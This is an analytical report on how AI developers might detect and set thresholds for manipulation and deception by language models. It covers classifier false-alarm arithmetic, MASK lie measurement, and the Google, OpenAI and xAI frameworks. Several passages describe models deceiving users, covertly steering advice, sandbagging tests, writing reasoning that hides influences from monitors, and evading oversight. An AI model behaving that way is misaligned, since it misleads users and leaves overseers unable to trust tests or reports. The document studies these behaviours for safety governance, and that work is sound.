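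The monitor also gave Astra a rating of 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks. Astra's misalignment rate could therefore be about 14% or about 0.06%, depending on how serious a problem must be to count. A developer that sets a threshold for manipulation needs to specify the severity as well as the rate, or trivial cases will determine the result.

Monitors that depend on the chain of thought may also become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to follow a constraint in its reasoning, such as avoiding particular words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length chains. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 almost never did (1.7%). Astra also tends to write shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence a monitor could use. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but it wrote its reasoning as if it had reached them independently.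 A fall in measured deception could therefore mean either that a model deceives people less or that its reasoning reveals less.

This matters less for manipulation, because much of the evidence, such as an appeal to guilt, is visible in the reply. Williams and colleagues also tested how much their graders relied on the chain of thought. In simulations with public conversations, their estimates of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders saw the reasoning and 3.1 when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models they used were released before Astra, but the result suggests that a developer can learn a lot from the replies alone.

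### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and its model covertly steers the user in 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000. If the classifier detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, it will raise 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms will be real, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

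False alarms need not ruin an estimate of the overall rate, because a developer can subtract them. Let π be the true share of conversations with covert steering, s the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of all conversations that it flags is

r = πs + (1 − π)f.

Rearranging gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f).

If the developer knows s and f exactly, this formula recovers the true rate of one in 100,000. But suppose the false-positive rate is really 0.11% and the developer assumes it is 0.1%. The classifier flags 0.1109% of conversations. The developer subtracts 0.1% and divides by 0.899, which gives about 0.0121%, or 12 in 100,000. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in f makes covert steering look 12 times as common as it is. If the false-positive rate were really 0.09%, the formula would give a negative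 number.

To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 384,000 innocent conversations. That estimate would still be too imprecise, because its uncertainty would be ten times the true rate of steering.

The problem largely disappears when the behaviour is more common. The table applies the same classifier to three true rates: the one in the example, Sharma and colleagues' figure for severe reality distortion potential, and OpenAI's figure for deception by GPT-5.2. The last column gives the error if the developer assumes f is 0.1% when it is really 0.11%.

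| True rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 12 times too high |
| 0.076% | 68,400 | 99,900 | 41% | 15% too high |
| 1.6% | 1.44 million | 98,400 | 94% | Less than 1% too high |

A developer could therefore set a workable limit on a behaviour that affects one conversation in 100, and probably one in 1,000, but this classifier alone would not be enough for one in 100,000. Model A from section 1, which covertly steers people in one advice conversation in ten, would exceed almost any sensible limit.

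Watching for changes instead of levels helps only if the classifier's error rates stay constant. If covert steering doubled from one to two in 100,000, there would be about 900 more flags a day, but a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.101% would add about as many. A new model with a warmer style, or a news event that led people to ask about different subjects, could easily cause a shift that small. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the variation. The fairest comparison would be to run the old and new models at the same time and assign users to them at random.

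### What human reviewers can fix

If people review a random sample of the flagged conversations, the estimate depends much less on an assumed false-positive rate. In the example, the classifier flags about 100,900 conversations. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of these, they will find about nine real cases. Allowing for chance, that implies between roughly 400 and 1,700 real cases among all those flagged. If they read 10,000, the range narrows to about 700 to 1,100. The true number is 900, so either estimate is far better than one that is 12 times too high.

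The reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they will add about ten mistaken cases to the nine real ones in the first sample and double the estimate. People often disagree about borderline manipulation (see Section 3). A developer could have two people judge each conversation separately and count only the cases both confirm, though this would miss some real ones.

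Reviewers can also discover mistakes that nobody anticipated. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them. When they looked at summaries of the flagged conversations, they found a group in which users demanded that Claude call *them* "Master". The classifier had matched the vocabulary it was meant to detect, but the roles were reversed.

Reviewers who check only the flagged conversations can't learn how many cases the classifier missed. In the example, it missed 100 cases among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would almost certainly find none, and by the rule of three they could conclude only that fewer than about 30,000 cases remained. They would do better to sample more heavily from conversations the classifier almost flagged, and weight the results to correct for this. If they read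 one in 50 of these conversations, each case they find counts as 50. Williams and colleagues propose the same approach for rare failures in simulated conversations.

A second classifier could reduce the reviewers' workload. Suppose it checks everything the first one flagged and confirms 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half are real. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Two language models working from the same definition would probably misjudge many of the same conversations, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

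### Steering that a transcript doesn't reveal

All these calculations assume that a careful reader of a conversation can tell whether the model steered the user, which is sometimes impossible. A model might gain a person's trust over several weeks and exploit it later, or give each of thousands of people a slight push that would seem reasonable on its own.

Steering that is spread over many of one person's conversations is hard to detect because most monitoring treats each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations separately for privacy reasons, and they acknowledge that this limits what they could infer about effects on users. Williams and colleagues' graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, although they could use the earlier messages as context. A developer could link a user's conversations and look for gradual changes, such as a growing reluctance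 to consult friends. But it would have to keep and analyse an intimate record of the user's life, and it still couldn't easily tell whether the model had caused the change.

A slight push across many users is easier to find, because it leaves a statistical pattern. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a comparison of two equally suitable pension funds, and the model recommends the first to 5,500 of them. No single recommendation would look suspicious, but an even-handed adviser would almost never get such a lopsided result by chance. The developer could then swap the funds' names and ask again. If the model still favours the same name, the funds' details don't explain its preference. The developer has to suspect a particular bias to use this method, so it would work best for obvious conflicts of interest, such as advice about the developer's own products or about AI regulation.

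Flattery poses a different difficulty, because users may be grateful to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. Users in the Claude study gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because many of those users expressed regret.

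Complaints and ratings are therefore poor indicators of flattery, and a developer that trains on them may make the model more flattering, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They are more useful for finding failures that annoy people. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find new kinds of misbehaviour by having a reasoning model examine how users respond. This can find problems that no tester thought to define, but users who don't notice they are being steered have little reason to respond unusually. To detect flattery, the classifier has to judge what the model said, whether or not the user liked it. The developer must still decide when encouragement becomes manipulation, and a supportive reply to a nervous job applicant should not count as manipulation.

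The hardest case is advice that is slanted but true. The adviser in section 1 who mentions one fund's bad year and leaves out the other's has said nothing false. The transcript doesn't contain the missing fact, so a classifier that sees only the transcript can't detect the omission. OpenAI's measure of deception would catch it only if the model's reasoning showed that it was deliberate.

A developer could take a random sample of advice conversations and have a second model, with access to reliable sources, list the facts that a sensible adviser would have mentioned. Reviewers would check whether the omissions consistently favoured one side. A single omission means little because every short answer leaves something out, but omissions that favoured the same side across hundreds of conversations would be good evidence of a slant. This would be slow and expensive, and it would work better for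 pensions than for politics, where people disagree about which facts matter.

### Privacy and unread conversations

Manipulation would often do the most damage in the most private conversations. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse or suicidal thoughts, and conversations about relationships had the highest rate of disempowerment potential. A monitoring programme that avoided sensitive subjects would miss much of the manipulation it was meant to find.

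Automated tools can limit how much of users' conversations people see. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic system in which language models classify conversations, group similar ones and write summaries without identifying details. OpenAI published only overall rates from its simulations. These methods work well for counting but conflict with the need for human review. During development, the Claude researchers noticed that some summaries did not perfectly match the underlying conversations, so a reviewer who reads only summaries can't fully check the classifier.

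A developer could ask randomly selected users for permission to have people read their conversations. Those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused, and users ashamed of depending on a chatbot might be especially likely to refuse. The developer could still count the classifier's flags for users who refused human review, and could partly correct for the difference by comparing the two groups' flag rates.

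Deleting old conversations also protects privacy, but it makes trends harder to study. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to look back over a year. A developer that wants to compare models over time should therefore record the rates as it goes, and either keep the same classifier or run the old and new classifiers side by side whenever it makes a change.

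A developer may also be unable to see much of its model's use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but they left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products. A model may well behave differently in those products. A retailer can instruct it to promote certain goods, and a companionship app earns more if people keep talking. A developer that publishes a model's weights sees even less, because anyone can run a copy on their own computers.

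A low rate of manipulation in the conversations a developer can monitor doesn't establish a low rate overall. If the developer monitors 60% of conversations and finds manipulation in 0.1% of them, the remaining 40% could contain almost none or a great deal. Business customers could help by running the developer's classifier on their own systems and reporting only the totals. They would have to trust the classifier, though, and a company that profited from manipulation would have a reason not to take part.

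### Monitoring begins after exposure

Monitoring can detect manipulation only after the model has manipulated someone. If the threshold is one case in 1,000 conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100,000 cases on the day it reached the threshold. Some of the people manipulated could reverse their decisions once the developer warned them, but others would already have sold a house or stopped taking a medicine.

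A limited release reduces this drawback. OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.2 came from trials before the full release, in which some users received the new model and others the old one. With a model as manipulative as model A, the first 1,000 advice conversations would contain about 100 cases, enough for the developer to stop the release. Model B, which steers one user in 10,000, is much harder to catch this way. The first 100,000 advice conversations would contain about ten cases, and the classifier in the earlier example would flag nine of them, along with roughly 100 false alarms. Reviewers could read every flagged conversation, but ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

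A developer can also start by monitoring how its own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built the tests mentioned in section 4 and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. This protected the public from an agent whose mistakes engineers could recognise. It would be less effective for manipulation, because employees of an AI company mostly use a model for work and know more than most people about its faults. To find out how a model treats lonely or frightened people, a developer would eventually have to let them use it, preferably in small numbers and after simulated conversations had shown a low rate of manipulation.

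## Should thresholds follow deception instead of task autonomy?

Developers have to decide what counts as manipulation, both when they test a model before release and when they monitor it afterwards, and people often disagree about borderline replies. Deception may be easier to identify because it requires someone to deliberately cause a false belief. Google, OpenAI and xAI all include deception, or the abilities a model needs for it, in their frameworks. None of them has a rule that would reliably catch a model that deceives its users, but their attempts show what such a rule would need.

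### The case for deception

The best argument for watching deception is that it can make a developer's other tests unreliable. A test of hacking or biology skills works only if the model is trying. A model can hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability in 95% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the test does not detect the ability, the chance that the model has it falls to about 1.2%. But if one in ten models with the ability would successfully hide it, the chance falls only to about 3.5%, which is nearly three times as high. High autonomy has no comparable effect, since an autonomous model that tries its best on every test still produces accurate results.

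Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) considers whether deception could have significantly distorted the evidence about the model's abilities, then addresses much the same question about the evidence on its goals.

Thresholds based on deception could also trigger earlier, because a model can deceive someone in a single reply. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from OpenAI's 2023 testing of GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. GPT-4 would have fallen far short of an autonomy threshold set at several days of human work.

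But these two arguments concern deception of different groups. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deception aimed at a model's developers, its evaluators and its users. Only deception of developers and evaluators casts doubt on the other safety tests. A model might flatter its users and still do its best on a biology exam, and the weak correlations between tasks in section 3 are a reason not to infer one kind of deception from another. A developer that adopts a deception threshold therefore needs to record whom the model deceived.

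### Google's move from autonomy to stealth

Google has already replaced an autonomy threshold with one related to deception. The first version of its framework, published in May 2024, had a separate category for autonomy. Google removed it in February 2025, explaining that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. Google called this section "deceptive alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control.

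The section had two critical levels, both based on situational awareness and stealth, which Google defined as the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it had enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google planned to respond with an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought in high-stakes uses. A model reached Level 2 if Google could not rule this out even with such monitoring. Google had no safeguard ready for Level 2 and listed the problem as future work.

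Version 3.0 kept both levels as an exploratory part of the framework. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 out of 11 for situational awareness and 1 out of 4 for stealth, and Google concluded that it had reached neither level.

In April 2026, Google turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. The definition barely changed, but the level now marks a risk of significant rather than severe harm. Google also no longer applies automated monitoring by default to models that reach it. Instead, it periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards such as monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

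Google has removed Level 2 and now relies on its two AI research thresholds for misalignment that could do severe harm. A model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at AI research could reach only the lower level, so Google has only partly replaced task ability with stealth.

### When Google considers propensity

Under version 3.1, a model's propensities affect Google's decision only after the model reaches the tracked level. Below that level, Google relies on the inability argument from section 1. Above it, Google can accept the risk of a public release or a high-risk internal use if it judges either that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, taking propensities into account, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. Strong evidence of good propensities can therefore be enough without additional safeguards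 on how Google uses the model, though Google must also judge its security adequate.

Under the rule, good propensities can excuse a model that is capable of stealth, but bad propensities cannot trigger a response if the model lacks that capability. The strategic deception that outside testers found in Gemini 3 Pro would therefore still require no response.

This makes some sense, because if a model is too clumsy to get away with deception, its developer will probably notice and can retrain it. But Google starts to rely on evidence about propensities just when that evidence becomes harder to trust. A model reaches the tracked level partly through situational awareness, and a model that is good at working out where it is running may also be good at recognising a test. So if Google is to accept the risk because a model has good propensities, it should want evidence that would remain valid even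 if the model suspected a test, such as its behaviour in simulated or real deployment.

It is also unclear when a model reaches the level. GovAI's reviewer, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition "notably vague" and complains that Google does not explain which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

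Google has a plausible set of tests in the stealth and situational awareness challenges it used for Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which introduced them, argues that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). That argument suited the old critical level, but the new tracked level concerns lesser harm, which a model might need less stealth to cause. Failing the challenges is therefore weaker evidence that a model is below the tracked level. A model reaches that level if Google "cannot rule out" the danger, which favours caution, but the framework doesn't specify how confident Google has to be.

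### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's thresholds combine autonomy with deception. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets out three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted, for example by underperforming on a test when told to |
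| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Evades human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out |

Combining task autonomy with deception makes sense for the risk OpenAI has in mind. To escape human control, a model would probably need to do a lot of skilled work without people noticing. One tier 2 example is hiding flaws in software so that an expert reviewer misses them, which takes both skill and concealment.

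The tiers are less useful for a model whose abilities are uneven. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify a model that could evade every monitor but worked no better than a junior employee. If tier 2 requires both abilities, that model would stay in tier 1. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, so it may still clarify this. All three tiers also describe what a model can do, not how often it deceives people in ordinary use.

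OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older and separate set of rules, does include propensity. It lists several "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as full triggers. One is "Undermining Safeguards", which OpenAI defines as a model's "ability and propensity" to act against the safeguards placed on it. Examples include deception, colluding with other models that are supposed to oversee it, and planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code. Sandbagging, another category, also covers both, while OpenAI defines long-range autonomy only as an ability.

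If OpenAI finds deception under "Undermining Safeguards" in a model that has reached a high or critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, it must show that its safeguards work despite that deception. OpenAI specifies no response to the finding for a model that has reached neither level in any of those areas.

The response to sandbagging has no such condition. OpenAI would either find a way to make the model show its full ability or assume a cautious upper limit on what it can do. In the earlier example, a developer that caught the model hiding other abilities would stop treating its failed test as reassuring. This is probably the most natural use of a deception finding, because it follows from the argument that deception makes other tests unreliable. However, it would not help users whom the model misled, and OpenAI lists it only as a potential response.

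### xAI's limit on lying

xAI went further and set a number. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, made it a condition of release that a model lie in fewer than half of cases on a public honesty test called MASK. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the condition in December. It had all four parts of a trigger: lying was the indicator, one in two was the threshold, MASK supplied the evidence, and the response was not to release the model.

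MASK is useful because it separates lying from being wrong. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, published 1,000 and kept back 500 to check whether developers had trained on the public ones. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.

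A language model then converts each answer into a definite claim, and a program compares the claims. If S is what the model states under pressure, B is what it believes and T is the truth, then

the model lies if S ≠ B, and it is mistaken if B ≠ T.

The poverty rate was in fact 11.4%. A model that writes that it was below 5% has lied if it believes the rate was above 5%, but is mistaken and honest if it believes what it wrote. MASK doesn't count a lie if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

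Among ten prominent models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to lie less. The result is still evidence against using general ability as a stand-in for honesty, which a framework does if its thresholds depend only on how much work a model can do.

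### Was one in two a sensible threshold?

xAI's limit of 50% was far too lenient. Eight of the ten models would have passed, including several that lied in more than 40% of cases. The limit was also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers count in a model's favour. A model could lie in 49% of cases, evade the question in the rest, and still meet xAI's condition. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded the question or had no clear belief in 23%. When Grok 2 gave a clear answer that could be compared with a clear belief, it lied about 82% of the time.

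xAI also failed to apply the limit. The critique reports that about a week after publishing the framework, the company announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that people would mostly use it for coding, so the result was not a serious concern. That may have been a reasonable view of the risk, but the framework made no exception for coding models or weaker ones.

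The limit no longer exists. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, does not mention MASK or any rate of dishonesty. xAI still lists deceiving users as a propensity that concerns it and still trains models against deception. But it now decides whether to release a model using risk tiers and an overall judgement of the evidence.

xAI continues to run a version of the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate of dishonesty is 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The company has changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, which means that nobody can compare these rates directly with the old limit. They do illustrate how the choice of threshold matters. A limit of 50% would be irrelevant to both models, while a rule that compared each model with its predecessor would have flagged a rate that nearly tripled. On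 a test of 1,000 questions, though, that would be a rise from about 7 lies to 19, so the developer should read those replies before drawing conclusions.

### Lies that somebody asked for

xAI had a good reason to change the scoring. The LessWrong critique gives an example from MASK in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, with instructions to convince tourists that a visit is a once-in-a-lifetime experience. A tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that answers yes has probably worked out that it is in a game or a test, and its answer is poor evidence that it would mislead a real customer.

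Many of the other lies in MASK are told on request. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario in the test. In one, the model is asked to produce disinformation. In another, its instructions give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. A model that complies may do real harm, but the intent comes from a person, so the problem is closer to misuse than to misalignment. According to the critique, MASK mostly measures whether a model puts helpfulness ahead of honesty, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own.

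That criticism is largely right, but the test still has some value. If a zoo's chatbot lies, it misleads the person relying on it whether or not the operator requested the lie. A model that lies readily for an operator is also a poor choice of adviser. But a misalignment trigger should count unrequested lies separately. Otherwise, a developer could set it off just by making a model more obedient, or avoid it by making the model refuse more often.

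MASK can also miss lies. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model that read whole transcripts often found lies in conversations that MASK had labelled honest, because the model under test had lied about something other than the fact MASK was checking. The paper accepts that MASK can still help compare models, but xAI's limit was absolute.

A model that misleads people consistently is a more awkward case. MASK treats the model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. If a model has learned to exaggerate the safety of its developer's products even when the question is neutral, its statement matches its supposed belief and MASK scores it as honest.

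### Misleading people with the truth

The definition of deception also determines what a trigger can catch. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines it as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". A trigger based on this definition would miss the adviser in section 1 that leaves out one fund's bad year, even if it did so on purpose.

Most existing tests share this weakness. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception and sorted them by how the model misleads people. All 50 tested fabrication (producing false content), nine tested omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading because of their framing or emphasis. None focused mainly on such statements. MASK excludes omissions by design. The researchers point out that a fact-checker can't catch a misleading statement if everything in it is true, so a model that deceives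 strategically may come to prefer such statements.

A wider definition creates the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically produces false beliefs, whatever caused it. In their example, a model tells someone that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information, have learned that people reward agreement, or be trying to keep the user engaged, and its reply is the same in each case. A trigger based on this definition would respond to a model that invents citations out of ignorance, which is a serious fault but calls for a different remedy than deliberate deception does.

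One way to tell these cases apart is to change the model's incentives and keep everything else the same. A developer could give a model the full records of two pension funds and ask it to compare them for a customer. In half of the trials, the background information would mention that the company running the service earns a commission on the first fund, but nobody would tell the model to favour that fund. If the model left out the first fund's bad year in 8% of answers without the commission and 30% with it, the 8% would be a rough measure of ordinary carelessness. Ignorance couldn't explain the difference of 22 percentage points, because the model had the same facts each time. The difference would show that the slant depends on who benefits, though it wouldn't prove that the model had a plan.

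Even a perfect test for deception would miss manipulation that causes no false belief, such as an appeal to guilt. A deception threshold could therefore supplement the limits on manipulative cues in section 3, but not replace them.

### Models A and B under three thresholds

The two models from section 1 illustrate what a developer would gain and lose by basing thresholds on deception instead of task autonomy. Model A is weak at engineering and covertly steers users in one advice conversation in ten, while model B is capable at research and does so in one in 10,000. Suppose the observed-deception threshold allows covert steering that creates a false belief in at most one advice conversation in 1,000, and that all of the two models' covert steering creates false beliefs.

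| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: can do the work of a research team | Not reached | Reached |
| Ability to deceive: Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Probably not reached | Probably reached |
| Observed deception: more than one advice conversation in 1,000 | Reached, if the test detects omissions | Not reached |

The ability threshold flags mostly the same models as the autonomy threshold. A model that can do a research team's work can probably also reason about its surroundings and how people are checking it, although an excellent researcher could in principle be very bad at lying. Model A is a weak agent and would probably fail the stealth challenges, however often it misled its users. A stealth threshold might therefore catch some dangerous models sooner than an autonomy threshold would, but it would probably still miss Model A.

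A model's skill at deception also doesn't show how often it deceives. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares 12 models' honesty on MASK with how often they won a game in which they had to pose as a loyal member of the crew. The correlation was −0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 12 models only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 in either direction would have been significant, and playing a game is very different from answering a question. Still, the result gives a developer no reason to infer one from the other.

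Only the observed-deception threshold catches A, and whether it does depends heavily on the test. If the test detects only false statements and fewer than one in 100 of A's steering conversations contain one, A's measured rate would be below one in 1,000 and the threshold would miss it. The threshold misses B, even though B's rare deceptions could be more dangerous than A's.

How a developer combines the thresholds also matters. If it required both high ability and frequent deception before adding safeguards, neither model would get them, because A lacks the ability and B deceives too rarely. If it required only one of the two, both models would get them. The second rule would flag more models, including some harmless ones, but a good result on one measure would not cancel a bad result on the other. Developers should therefore add deception as an indicator and keep their autonomy thresholds.

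The developer could also set a stricter limit on deception aimed at itself. One misleading answer in 10,000 might be tolerable from a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but not from a model that reports the results of safety tests. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30,000 trials with no misleading answers to be confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

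## Would usage policy handle manipulation better?

A developer could also handle manipulation outside its thresholds, through rules for customers, rules for the model's conduct, and investigations after release. OpenAI has broadly taken this approach since April 2025. It works fairly well when a person uses a model to manipulate others, but much less well when a model manipulates people unprompted, because no customer has broken a rule and OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular response.

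### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a risk category with its own thresholds. A model reached the highest threshold, "Critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped the category and did not include persuasion in its list of subjects for further research, which included sandbagging and long-range autonomy.

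The first reason OpenAI gave was that its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views. It also said it would keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being, and keep investigating misuse such as influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Finally, it judged that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm, which section 8 examines.

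Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), an article in Fortune, reports that OpenAI would stop testing models for manipulation risk before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models.

There is a good case for handling manipulation through usage policy, because whether a persuasive text does harm depends largely on how someone uses it. A speech in favour of a candidate is ordinary politics if a supporter reads it at a rally, but not if someone posts it from 5,000 fake accounts. The model would write the same speech in both cases, so a test before release couldn't tell them apart, but an investigator could find the fake accounts. Persuasive skill can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a threshold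 for persuasive ability would count that success against the model. A usage policy also lets OpenAI close one propagandist's account without withholding the model from everyone else.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that since February 2024 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that violated its usage policies. They included scammers, propagandists and authoritarian governments. The figure shows that OpenAI catches offenders, but not how many it misses.

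One AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found the new approach reasonable. He argued that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical or biological attack. The disagreements over borderline cues in section 3 give his argument some support.

### The reaction

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks. The company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its guidelines on development and use. He thought it was unclear how this would work in politics.

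Others were more critical. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at Brookings, objected that the danger depends on who is being persuaded and could be very serious for children or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. If OpenAI no longer tests for persuasion, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has done this.

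In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz challenges the assumption that people could correct the harm afterwards. OpenAI's criteria cover harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and persuasion usually seems to be neither. But a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, for instance by convincing them that it was not very persuasive. Mowshowitz agrees that society should deal with many of the milder risks, but he expects the problem to begin well below the old Critical threshold and thinks a developer should be tracking it long before then.

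The experiments in section 3 do not show persuasion that strong. Even when Gemini was told to manipulate people, about half of those who began on the opposite side of a policy question stayed there. A model would also have to win over most of the people able to stop it, including those who never talk to it. A milder version of Mowshowitz's argument is easier to accept. People who adopt a false belief from a chatbot often rate the conversation highly (see section 5), so a developer that waits for complaints will learn little about these cases.

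Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. He explained in a footnote that he was not very worried about models changing people's views, the focus of OpenAI's category, but was somewhat worried about their capabilities for manipulation and deception. A developer can reasonably decide that persuasion needs no threshold and still want one for deception. OpenAI kept deception as a research subject, but as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards, which doesn't cover a model that misleads ordinary users.

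### Manipulation returns without tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back into its published rules, but in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework. This document explains how the company meets specific legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

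The new framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI defines it as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The definition is broad enough to include a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, but the examples all suggest campaigns run by people.

OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and describes three tiers of risk. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach there exploratory and says many of these risks are best addressed at the level of the whole system, for example by monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

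OpenAI describes the framework as a public summary, so it may have set the tiers that the EU code requires without publishing them. Under the framework, if the remaining risk from a model exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it without further measures to reduce that risk. But without a published tier or estimate, nobody outside the company can tell how much manipulation would exceed that level.

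### A user asks for propaganda

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should refuse a campaigner who asks for social media posts that play on young British adults' money worries to turn them against the government. The document uses almost exactly this request as an example. The model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. If a user describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it should offer general arguments and relevant information without tailoring its persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

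If the model complies anyway, OpenAI can still enforce its usage policies. They forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or interfere in elections. They also ban political campaigning, which *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. Customers who break these rules may lose some or all of their access.

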